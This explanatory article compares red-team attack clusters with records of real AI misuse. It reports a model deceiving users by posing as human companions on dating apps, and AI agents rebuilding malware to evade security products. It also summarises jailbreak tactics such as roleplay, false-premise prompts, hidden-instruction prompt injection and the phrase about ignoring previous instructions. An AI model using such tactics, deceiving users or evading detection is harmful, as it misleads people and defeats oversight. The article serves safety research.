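# Red-team attack clusters compared with clusters of real-world misuse

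## Two sources of knowledge about harmful use

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, red-team their models before release and use the results to train the models and build filters. Red teaming is crowdsourced when many lay workers can take part, usually for a small fee per task, and commissioned when the developer picks the testers, such as chemists or security specialists. An attempt is a single red-team conversation aimed at one harmful result.

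Developers also learn about harm from what people do with a model after its release. A model's production traffic consists of its users' conversations and the requests that other companies' software sends it through an API (a programming interface). Developers keep nearly all of this traffic private. Outsiders have to rely on public chat logs, which are released datasets of real user conversations such as WildChat, and on threat-intelligence reports, in which a developer describes misuse that it investigated and stopped.

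No published study appears to compare red-team results with recorded misuse across all kinds of harm, so a comparison has to draw on the primary sources for each. The two sets of sources are hard to match because they contain quite different information, even about a single familiar crime.

### Fraud in three records

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid crowdworkers to talk to an assistant and get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Each worker wrote a short description of the plan, conversed for around four turns, picking the more harmful of two replies each time, and then rated the attempt's success from 0 to 4. In an invented example, a worker writes down a plan to get help with cheating a pensioner out of his savings, asks for that help, is refused, asks again with an excuse, and rates how well the attempt worked.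 The pensioner does not exist, and the criminal purpose is obvious from the conversation, since an attempt whose harm nobody could see there would be unlikely to get a high rating.

A provider's logs of real fraud are more mundane. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that the company had banned from ChatGPT. The scammers mostly asked for simple work such as translation. They also had the model write messages, social media posts and text for the websites of fake investment firms, and one scam center in Myanmar used it to draw up schedules and allocate desks and dormitory places. The more ambitious operators pasted in messages they had apparently received from targets and asked the model to reply as an invented investment expert. Most of these requests could have come from an ordinary office. The logs also contain many requests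 from people trying to identify scams. OpenAI estimated, without giving a method, that people use ChatGPT for this up to three times more often than scammers use it to run scams.

The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp, which took the company to a network of accounts in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that press reports have linked to scam compounds. An operation here means the connected activity of one actor or group, often across many accounts and conversations. By comparing the accounts, the investigators could see that one network was running romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation schemes at once. They could also trace the order of the messages, from outreach to a stranger, to emotional pressure, to a demand for money (the company calls these stages the ping, the zing and the sting). Other conversations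 in the network recorded workers' debts and disciplinary fines, which suggests that some of the scammers may themselves have been victims of trafficking. The investigators could not establish how much damage the network did. They inferred from the scammers' own messages that it may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but they could not verify the losses of thousands of dollars that those messages mentioned.

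Sometimes fraud can be seen only by looking at the whole operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and had Claude play most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 artificial personas talking with at least 25,000 people, who paid for refills of a limited message allowance. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". That may be slightly too strong, because in a few sampled exchanges the harm did appear in the model's reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, though the model stayed in character. Still, nobody could have learned from the chats alone that the operator was selling human company.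 This is account-level abuse, meaning misuse that shows only in the pattern across conversations or accounts, each of which may look harmless.

Even a provider's full logs hold only the part of a fraud that passes through its model. In one romance scam in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), targeted social media advertisements seem to have played a large part in drawing people in. A threat-intelligence report covers only a small, hand-picked part of those logs. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel activity it had found, and untypical of misuse in general. By comparison, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 for breaches of any of its policies, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. The case studies are therefore good evidence of how a kind of misuse works but very poor evidence of how common it is.

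### Embeddings and clusters

A million conversations are too many for people to read, so researchers use software to sort them by content. First, a language model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Texts with similar meanings have points close together, so a request for a wedding speech should be near a request for a birthday toast and far from a question about tax.

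The second step, clustering, finds groups of neighboring points. Each group, or cluster, contains conversations with similar content. In k-means, a common method, the analyst chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* provisional centers among the points. It assigns every point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its points, and repeats until the centers stop moving. Each round reduces the total of ‖x − μ‖², the squared distance between a conversation's point x and its center μ, or leaves it unchanged. Different starting positions can produce different groups. A person or a model then reads a sample from each group and gives it a title. Instead of using a clustering algorithm, Ganguli and colleagues flattened their embeddings into a two-dimensional map and marked the groups by hand.

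Clusters depend a good deal on the analyst's choices. Anthropic's tool for clustering Claude conversations, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), first has a model extract one "facet" of each conversation, such as its topic or the task, and then embeds that facet. In three invented conversations, a husband wants a love letter to his wife translated, a scammer wants one translated for a target, and a widow asks whether a love letter she received is a scam. Clustering by task groups the first two under translation. If the facet is topic instead, the widow's question may well end up in a cluster about online fraud and the scammer's request in one about romance, so someone who opens the fraud cluster would see the possible victim's question but not the scammer's request.

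Clio also discards every cluster that comes from too few accounts or too few conversations, to protect privacy. A group that uses a couple of accounts for a kind of misuse nobody else attempts would not appear in the published clusters.

### Hazard categories and tactics

A hazard category is a named type of harm that someone seeks or causes, such as fraud or self-harm. A tactic is the way a person presents a request to get past a refusal. The two vary independently. Someone who wants help with fraud can ask for it outright, wrap it in a short story, or split it into innocent-looking pieces, and the hazard category is fraud each time. Ganguli and colleagues found in informal tests that they could get offensive output by asking the model to play a malevolent character. They called this a roleplay attack, a label that applies whether the character abuses a minority or plans a robbery.

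Red teaming and real misuse have to be compared by hazard category, with tactics treated separately. A red-team dataset and a log of real use may both have a group labeled "roleplay", but the shared label doesn't imply that the harms match. The studio with the dating apps also used something that looked like roleplay, but as the product it was selling.

Hazard categories are hard to compare across sources because each source draws up its own list. Anthropic sorts its 2026 cases into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons development, and illicit distillation (harvesting a model's answers in bulk, against its terms, to train another model). Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers tag attempts with labels that include "Non violent unethical behavior", for which the examples were lying and cheating. Some conversations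 with that tag might count as fraud on Anthropic's list, but many would not. Anyone drawing up a crosswalk, a table that maps one source's categories onto another's, has to make many decisions of this kind.

### What OpenAI expected of GPT-3, and what it saw

Comparing the two sources means asking which hazards appear in only one of them, and whether each gap reflects actual use or how the data were collected. A hazard may be missing from red-team data because testers never thought of it. Anthropic wrote in the post introducing its clustering tool, *Clio* (2024), that red teaming relies on "knowing what to look for in advance". A hazard may be missing from a developer's misuse records because hardly anyone does it, or because those who do it use another company's model, hide it well, or do something the developer's detectors do not cover.

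In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, its text-generating model, through an API. Twenty-one months later, it published OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), an account of what had gone wrong. OpenAI had prepared for people to use GPT-3 to produce misleading political content and Codex, its model for writing code, to produce malware. It had worried most about influence operations, which are organized campaigns to sway public opinion by deceptive means. In October 2021, it held a workshop with two university research centers and 30 disinformation researchers, machine-learning experts and policy analysts, which led to OpenAI's *Forecasting potential misuses of language models for disinformation campaigns* (2023).

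OpenAI then saw "hundreds of actors" misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. It gives as examples spam that promoted dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of the misuse at all, and had anticipated other kinds but not how much of them there would be. It does not say which of these descriptions fits each example. Spam was probably anticipated but more common than expected, since the 2020 paper that presented GPT-3 had already listed spam and phishing among possible misuses, along with misinformation, in a passage that DevPath's *Navigating Risks* reproduces.

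OpenAI had written its guidelines and built its detection systems around the risks it foresaw. It also capped the length of GPT-3's output, because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater danger.

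OpenAI published no counts by type of misuse, so the claim that real misuse looked different rests on the company's own impression of its cases. That impression is somewhat more credible because the detection systems were initially tuned to political content and malware, and one would expect any resulting bias to have turned up too much of both. Still, OpenAI never claims that influence operations were absent, and some may have gone unnoticed, since a political comment from an invented citizen reads much like a real one and is harder to recognize in a log than thousands of advertisements for a false cure. The API also had a waitlist until shortly before the post appeared, which limited who could misuse the model.

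The feared kinds of misuse appeared later, when models were stronger and had many more users. OpenAI has published threat-intelligence reports since early 2024, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's model. Anthropic's 2026 cases include a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. OpenAI's forecast therefore looks more premature than wrong, and a gap between expected and observed misuse in one year may have closed a few years later.

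Logs of real influence operations also contain activity that the word "disinformation" doesn't suggest. In a case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the accounts used fabricated personas, some of them Chinese immigrants to the United States, to encourage an influencer who criticized the country. They also asked ChatGPT to extract usernames from text, remove hyperlinks, format data for worksheets and polish their work reports.

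## What red-team clusters contain and how they are made

Companies have little incentive to publish what their red teams try, since the results can embarrass them. But in August 2022 Anthropic released 38,961 attempted attacks by crowdworkers on its early models. The success rates in that dataset are out of date, because the largest model had only 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the work ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

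The data have stayed in use longer. Meta used them in the safety training of Llama 2-Chat (Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter, *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, 2024). *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) uses seven safety categories, including animal abuse, and takes some of its prompts from a benchmark that consists mostly of Anthropic's attempts. Choices that a few hundred people made in 2022 therefore still have some influence on what researchers test for.

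### Who wrote the attempts

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. The researchers told workers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a short list of example topics. They also asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per conversation. Workers decided for themselves what counted as harmful. To protect them, the researchers encouraged them to pick only topics they could tolerate, which probably made the most distressing subjects less common.

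Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each completed set of five conversations, so a fast worker earned more per hour. Some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting word for a certain kind of person, starting with a certain letter, and changed the person and the letter each time. The researchers saw this as a predictable result of Mechanical Turk's incentive for speed.

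About 50 people produced about 80% of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey, none were under 25 and only two were 65 or older. Two thirds had a college degree, twice the share in the US population. Ganguli and colleagues checked whether the prolific workers had distorted their main results, on how hard each model was to attack, and found that they had not. The check did not cover what the attempts were about. Someone who wrote 600 conversations could in principle have filled a whole cluster alone. The released data include an anonymous number for each worker, so this would be easy to check.

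The workers did not know which of several models they were talking to. Some of the models had gone through safety training, but 17,739 attempts, or 46%, went to a 52-billion-parameter model whose only protection was 14 well-behaved example conversations to imitate. Anthropic wanted extra data from this model to train another model to score how harmful replies are. Across all the models, workers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful.

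### Drawing the map by hand

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Ganguli and colleagues ran each transcript through their 52-billion-parameter model and averaged the lists from the 48th layer across the transcript to get one embedding per attempt. They then flattened the embeddings into a map with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbors close together, and drew an ellipse around each group of points that shared a theme.

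Many of the clusters were expected from the instructions, such as attempts to get discriminatory or offensive remarks. The researchers were more surprised by a small cluster of subtle attempts to get misinformation and another about animal abuse. Attempts to get advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language.

One cluster held 916 attempts to obtain personal information, such as a named person's address. The researchers looked at some of the replies and found that the model had invented addresses. A worker might well have rated an invented address as a success because it looked real. The researchers could not easily check other details, such as social security numbers, so they removed whatever their filter caught before releasing the data.

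### Twenty tags and a low level of agreement

The researchers also had people label a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, half with the model that imitated examples and half with a model of the same size that had gone through safety training. Three reviewers read each transcript and chose up to two of 20 tags. The researchers compiled the tags from published lists of language-model harms, websites' guidelines for moderating posts, and the 100 most harmful conversations in the dataset.

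The five most common tags, in the order in which Ganguli and colleagues list them, were:

1. Discrimination and injustice
2. Hate speech and offensive language
3. Violence and incitement
4. Nonviolent unethical behavior, such as lying and cheating
5. Bullying and harassment

Among these five, attempts at nonviolent unethical behavior had the highest success rate, perhaps because they were subtler. Less common tags included child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and human trafficking, terrorism and organized crime, and animal abuse. Harandizadeh and colleagues give a longer list of the dataset's labels that mixes the reviewers' tags with the names of the hand-drawn clusters. It also includes fraud and deception, weapons, property crime and vandalism, substance abuse, and conspiracy theories.

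Most of the top five would fit in a social network's content rules, partly because the researchers consulted such rules. The task is another reason, since workers had to get the assistant to say something bad. A racist remark is bad as soon as the assistant makes it, while advice on cheating somebody does most of its harm later, when a person acts on it.

"Other" was also a common tag, which Ganguli and colleagues took as a sign that no fixed list is likely to cover everything people try. A count based on the named tags therefore leaves out a good part of the sample.

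The reviewers often disagreed about whether an attempt had worked. The researchers measured this with Fleiss's kappa, which expresses the agreement among several raters after allowing for chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of ratings that agree, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If half of all pairs would agree by chance and 66% did agree, κ would be 0.32. The researchers found this same value on the five-point success scale for four raters (the worker who made the attempt and the three reviewers). It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the worker. They describe this as "poor to fair agreement".

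So it is hard to put much weight on small differences in success between kinds of attempt. The kappa values measure only reviewers' agreement on success, not on the tags.

### A second clustering of the same attempts

Harandizadeh and colleagues counted only 742 transcripts with tags, so they clustered the whole dataset again. They used BERTopic, a software package that runs several standard steps in sequence. A small language model first turned each transcript into an embedding, and UMAP reduced the embeddings to five dimensions. The HDBSCAN algorithm then grouped points that were densely packed. Unlike k-means, it leaves points in sparse regions ungrouped, as outliers. Finally, BERTopic described each group, or "topic", by its most distinctive words.

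The procedure gave 38 topics, which held 27,596 attempts. The other 11,365, or 29% of the dataset, were outliers. The ten largest topics were as follows, with plain descriptions in place of the lists of keywords:

| Topic | Attempts | Share of all 38,961 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and racism | 3,484 | 8.9% |
| Theft, especially of cars | 3,135 | 8.0% |
| Sex | 2,877 | 7.4% |
| No clear subject, mostly remarks to or about the assistant | 2,463 | 6.3% |
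| Addresses and other personal information | 1,713 | 4.4% |
| Illegal drugs | 1,601 | 4.1% |
| Violence and abuse | 1,469 | 3.8% |
| Bombs | 838 | 2.2% |
| Sexual orientation and gender identity | 659 | 1.7% |
| Hacking and passwords | 626 | 1.6% |

Smaller topics include poisoning, guns, hiding a body, pranks, suicide, film piracy and cannibalism. Seven of the 38 topics are about groups of people: race, sexuality, women, Jews, Muslims, religion in general and body weight. Together they hold 5,778 attempts, about a fifth of those that BERTopic grouped. One topic consists of 172 requests for offensive terms that begin with a given letter, so it reflects a template the workers used. No topic is about fraud, although "fraud and deception" is one of the dataset's labels. Some attempts at fraud may be among the outliers or in the large topic on theft.

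The two clusterings have the same broad subjects, but their cluster sizes differ a lot. BERTopic put 1,713 attempts under personal information, while Anthropic's researchers counted 916 in their ellipse. Both used the same transcripts, so the difference must come from the embeddings and from where each method set the group's boundary. Cluster size is therefore a poor estimate of how many people tried something.

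The analysts' settings also determined which rare subjects could appear. Harandizadeh and colleagues set HDBSCAN to ignore any group of fewer than 150 attempts, and the smallest topic it returned, on stabbing, has 152. Other themes probably fell just below the limit. The workers gave their top success rating to 22% of the outliers, the attempts that fell into no topic, and to 23% of the attempts in topics. Many outliers therefore look like ordinary attempts on subjects that few other people chose.

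Both sets of clusters partly reflect how the model replied, because BERTopic was run on full transcripts and Anthropic's researchers averaged over every token. In the BERTopic results, the topic on violence has "violence hotline" among its most distinctive terms, the one on suicide has "suicide prevention", and the one on poisoning has "poison control". These phrases sound much more like a cautious assistant than like someone trying to make it misbehave. Transcripts from two workers who asked for the same thing could fall into different clusters if the model answered one worker and gave the other a hotline number.

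Harandizadeh and colleagues then matched each topic by hand to one of the dataset's labels, and each label to one of five broad types of risk. Some of the matches are doubtful. They filed the hacking topic under identity theft, and a topic of 251 attempts with keywords such as "train dog", "barking" and "puppy" under animal abuse. The results agreed well with the reviewers' tags for three of the five types: malicious uses, discriminatory or hateful content, and personal information. They agreed poorly for misinformation and for harms that arise from the conversation itself, such as those to a user in a mental health crisis, and the researchers left both types out of the rest of the analysis. Misinformation attempts were scattered across the map. This makes sense because a false claim about a vaccine shares most of its vocabulary with other conversations about vaccines and very little with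 a false claim about an election.

The paper examines whether Anthropic's scoring model treats all kinds of harm alike. Among the attempts that workers had given the top rating, the model scored replies containing personal information as less harmful than the others. The paper describes this as a weakness, though the lower scores may be partly fair because many of the addresses could have been invented.

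### What the workers did not try

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their data. Their models were trained on Python code as well as ordinary text, but they saw no attempts to make a model write a harmful program. They could have mentioned this possibility in the instructions, but preferred not to steer participants for fear of limiting their creativity.

That gap is narrower than it may sound. BERTopic's hacking topic, whose keywords include "malware" and "passwords", shows that hundreds of conversations did touch on computer crime. The workers apparently asked the assistant to explain it and did not think to have the assistant do the work. A crosswalk would therefore show the hazard as present in the dataset if the row were labeled "cybercrime", but not if it were labeled "malicious code".

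The released dataset also lacks one tactic, the roleplay attack, which Anthropic's staff knew from their own informal tests. Workers used other tactics to get the large amount of offensive text in the dataset.

### The DEF CON challenges

The crowdworkers chose their own subjects, but the organizers of a much larger event at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, chose them in advance. Over two and a half days in August 2023, 2,244 people attacked models from eight developers. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers as Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Each contestant had 50 minutes and picked from 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Seven judges scored the results, and the winners each received a graphics card.

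The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the wording of every task and the number of conversations about it. They also match each task to a principle in the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, such as privacy or protection from algorithmic discrimination. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports how often the judges accepted submissions for some of the tasks:

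| Task | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | over half |
| Get a calculation wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Grant administrator rights at a fictitious firm | 1,378 | over half |
| Assert that an invented place exists | 1,069 | 61% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than others | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |
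| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat majority and minority groups inconsistently | 191 | 40% |

The event produced 17,469 conversations in all. Contestants submitted 6,384 of them and the judges accepted 2,702, which is 42%. (The slides give 45.39%, which does not fit their own counts, and ITPro Today takes the 2,702 for the total number of submissions.)

These categories are very different from Anthropic's. In eight of the tasks, participants had to get the model to state a falsehood about geography, politics, economics, law, civic rights, a well-known person, its own qualifications or arithmetic. Together, these tasks accounted for 35% of the conversations. In Anthropic's data, the five topics that Harandizadeh and colleagues labeled as misinformation (Donald Trump, Covid, abortion, companies and the war in Ukraine) make up 3.5% of the attempts. The difference probably comes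 from the tasks the organizers set, since there is no reason to think that people at DEF CON were ten times more interested in falsehoods than workers on Mechanical Turk.

None of the 21 tasks named fraud, weapons, drugs, sexual content or self-harm. Only the surveillance task was specifically to get instructions that someone could use against another person. Two other tasks, with 1,321 conversations in total, specified only a tactic, prompt injection (text meant to override a model's instructions), and allowed any harmful response as the goal. Anyone comparing the tasks with a list of harms has to set these two aside or read their conversations one by one.

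The most popular task was to get the model to reveal a hidden credit card number that belonged to nobody. Contestants had 50 minutes and could tell at once whether an approach had worked, which may be why so many people tried it.

The findings on tactics may be more useful than the counts. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints a summary by the organizers, who found that the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting. Asking a question with a false premise worked well. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the largest producer of iron affected the world economy, and the model described the country's reserves of high-quality ore. A misinformed user could have asked the same question in good faith. By contrast, telling a model to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580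 tries.

The two accounts differ on roleplay. The organizers' summary lists it among the successful strategies, while ITPro Today reports that the models mostly resisted well-known versions, such as a request to play an evil twin or a kindly grandmother. Both could be right if developers had trained their models against the well-known roleplays and contestants did better with ones they invented, but that is a guess. The success rates are averages over very different systems, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied models with additional safety layers.

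*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes how organizers can use public events not only to find weaknesses but also to make people aware of how AI systems fail and to bring in communities' concerns. A task list written for those last two purposes will lean toward bias and civic misinformation. The exercise that Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, ran with Humane Intelligence in late 2024 went further and focused on a single hazard. Over 350 participants in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, as Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports.

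At DEF CON in 2024, the organizers replaced the board of tasks with a description of what OLMo, an openly available language model, was supposed to do, and challenged hackers to find behavior that did not fit it. Behavior could therefore count as a flaw without harming anyone. *To Err is AI* (2024) counts 495 participants, who prepared 200 "flaw reports" and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the event as "less flashy and more procedural" than the previous year's.

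### Experts, products and agents

Some hazards need testers who know the subject. Some of Ganguli and colleagues' workers asked for instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine, but it was unclear whether they could tell a correct answer from nonsense. The researchers suggested bringing in specialist organizations for such cases. They also compared their results with an earlier exercise on DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, for which OpenAI had picked testers by expertise. Those testers reported bias, harassment and disinformation, as the crowdworkers did, but they also reported copyright and trademark problems, which Anthropic's researchers had neither found nor looked for. BERTopic's piracy topic is similar, but it involves users breaking the law to get free films, while an image generator may itself copy a protected design.

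Testers' findings also depend on the system they test. Anthropic's workers used a chat window, and the researchers point out that language models also run inside recommendation systems, classifiers and other software. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of Microsoft's red team, which tests finished products. A product can have weak points that a chat window lacks. An email assistant, for example, reads messages from strangers, who can hide instructions to the model in them. The user is then the victim, whereas in all 38,961 of Anthropic's attempts the person typing played the wrongdoer.

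Hidden instructions have become a central concern with AI agents, which are models that take actions such as sending messages or running software. In a competition reported by The Decoder, attacks using hidden instructions worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks the tester typed in directly. In spring 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Gray Swan held a month-long public contest with $171,800 in prizes. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about 62,000 of them succeeded, or roughly 3%. That is 46 times as many attempts as in Anthropic's dataset, but all of them targeted 44 harmful behaviors the organizers had specified.

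The categories for agents are organized differently again. In the competition that The Decoder describes, the researchers sorted the target behaviors into confidentiality breaches, conflicting objectives, prohibited information and prohibited actions, which are mostly ways for an agent to break its rules. A prohibited action could be a fraudulent payment or a deleted file, so matching these four categories to hazard categories such as fraud or self-harm requires reading the individual behaviors.

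UK AISI also has experts attack models, and for some kinds of malicious request it measures how much work they need to get past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart, although the experts found a weakness in every system they tested. Measuring effort helps a developer tell whether its safeguards are improving. It doesn't show how many people would ever make the request, because the experts already had the request when they started.

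## What clustering real conversations reveals

Reading users' conversations intrudes on their privacy and can distress the staff who do it. Clio, the clustering tool that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic presented in December 2024, uses a language model to do most of the reading. Outside researchers can cluster only public chat logs, and the two largest come from free websites whose visitors were probably not typical users.

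### From conversations to cluster titles

Clio works on a sample of conversations. To get a general picture of how people use Claude, Tamkin and colleagues sampled a million from eight days in October 2024. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user is asking for overall, in at most two sentences. The answer is one facet of the conversation. The model's instructions are to leave out names and other identifying details, to be specific about harmful content and to "assume neither good nor bad faith". Simple facets, such as the number of turns, don't require a model.

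An embedding model then converts each summary into 768 numbers, and k-means sorts the summaries into *k* clusters, often thousands. Anthropic does not publish its values of *k*. Someone who knew them could estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed because it was too small to form its own cluster.

Because Clio embeds a short English summary of each conversation, two people who ask for the same thing in Hindi and in Spanish can end up in the same cluster. A summary of the request should also contain little of the model's reply, whereas replies influenced both clusterings of Anthropic's red-team data. But any detail missing from the summary has no effect on which cluster the conversation ends up in.

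Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, writes a title and a short description for each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so the title reflects what sets the cluster apart. It is prompted to write titles as specific as "Generate blog spam for gambling websites".

Thousands of titles are still too many for an analyst to read, so Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. The titles may not all fit into the model's input at once, so the software first sorts them into neighborhoods of about 40 similar clusters. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighborhood, merges near-duplicates from different neighborhoods, and places every cluster in the category that fits it best. It then renames each category to suit the clusters that ended up there. The process repeats, one level at a time, until the top level is short enough to browse. With L levels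 in all, Clio aims for each level to have

(n_top / n_base)^(1/(L − 1))

times as many entries as the level below. With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 categories at the top and three levels, the ratio is 1/10, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

An analyst can browse the result as a tree or a map, and color the map by another facet, such as language or the share of requests Claude refused. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Most of what they found was mundane. The largest category, developing websites and mobile apps, made up just over 10% of the million conversations.

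### Testing the clusters on invented chats

Nobody knows the true mix of topics in real traffic, so Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial chats whose topics they had chosen. They listed 20 broad topics, such as financial planning, and used a version of Claude trained only to be helpful to invent narrower subjects and user prompts for each. Claude then continued the conversations, producing 19,476 chats spread evenly over 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered the chats without knowing their topics, then matched each cluster to the closest of the 20 topics. 94% of the chats ended up under their original topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was at least 92% in every language.

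The researchers then repeated the test with 19,488 chats on 18 harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, and accuracy fell to 84%. They think Claude was sometimes evasive about such material when it wrote and summarized the chats. Some of the topics, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice, also overlapped.

Clio was therefore less accurate on the content that matters most to a safety team. Even the 84% probably overstates its accuracy on real conversations, because a model wrote each test chat to fit a named topic, and the topic must usually have been obvious. Real misuse, such as a scammer's request for a translation, is often harder to recognize.

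Checks on real conversations gave higher figures, though on a much smaller sample. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. For the half of the conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, the figure was 98%. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the most harmful one. Reviewers also found that about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

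The broader categories can be odd when Clio generates them itself. In one trial on the artificial chats, it put many of the geopolitics questions under a heading about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. An analyst who browses only the top level could easily miss a subject filed this way.

### Safety runs without the privacy thresholds

When Anthropic uses Clio to study ordinary use, Clio protects privacy by leaving personal details out of its summaries, discarding clusters with too few accounts or conversations, using a model that writes titles without private information, and using another model to remove any cluster description that still contains some. In a check on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw texts could have identified a person, a small group or a particular organization. This fell to about 1.5% after summarization and to zero in the final cluster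 descriptions.

The safety team drops the final removal step and the size thresholds because both would hide the people it is looking for. The team can also trace a cluster back to its accounts, which ordinary runs do not allow. Only a few staff can see these results, and staff read the conversations before Anthropic bans anyone, rather than relying on a cluster alone.

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases from these runs. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, and a reviewer who saw only one would probably have taken it for routine marketing. Together the accounts formed an automated network that used the free version of Claude to produce search-engine spam, a clear case of account-level abuse, and Anthropic removed them.

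In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get Claude to engage in sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic prohibits explicit content but doesn't usually remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In the remaining case, the owners of accounts with unusually heavy traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission.

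Several of the abusers used formats that a search for repeated text would have missed. Clio still grouped their conversations because the summaries had similar meanings. The paper doesn't report how many accounts or conversations were involved in any of the three cases, so the cases don't show how common such misuse is.

### Looking for surprises around a launch and an election

Anthropic also runs Clio when it expects new kinds of misuse. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by itself. The company had red-teamed this ability beforehand but did not think it could foresee every problem, so after the release it clustered a large sample of conversations in which Claude used a computer. The safety team adjusted its safeguards and took action against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues do not say what those accounts had done.

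Anthropic gives more detail about the 2024 US general elections. In the months before the vote, Claude identified conversations related in any way to US politics or voting, and Clio clustered them. Anthropic was worried about disinformation aimed at particular groups and impersonation of candidates or officials. Many of the clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material.

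Writing a leaflet for a candidate is legal and common. It counts as misuse here only because Anthropic forbids using Claude for political campaigns, so another company's records might not include it. The result is also weak evidence that there was no organized disinformation, because Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

### Finding what the safety classifiers miss

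Anthropic has separate safety classifiers, models that automatically flag harmful conversations. To find out where they go wrong, Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 conversations from two weeks around the election and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. Across clusters, the correlation was r = 0.71, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship.

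The most useful clusters were those far from the general trend. A high rating with few flags suggested that the classifiers were missing something. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which the rules also forbid. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Users in unflagged conversations did not necessarily get what they asked for, because Claude may have refused.

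Clusters with many flags and low ratings pointed to false alarms. The classifiers flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details and the rules forbid tracking people. They also flagged security-related programming questions and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A developer that used its flags to measure misuse would have counted some job seekers and gamers as wrongdoers.

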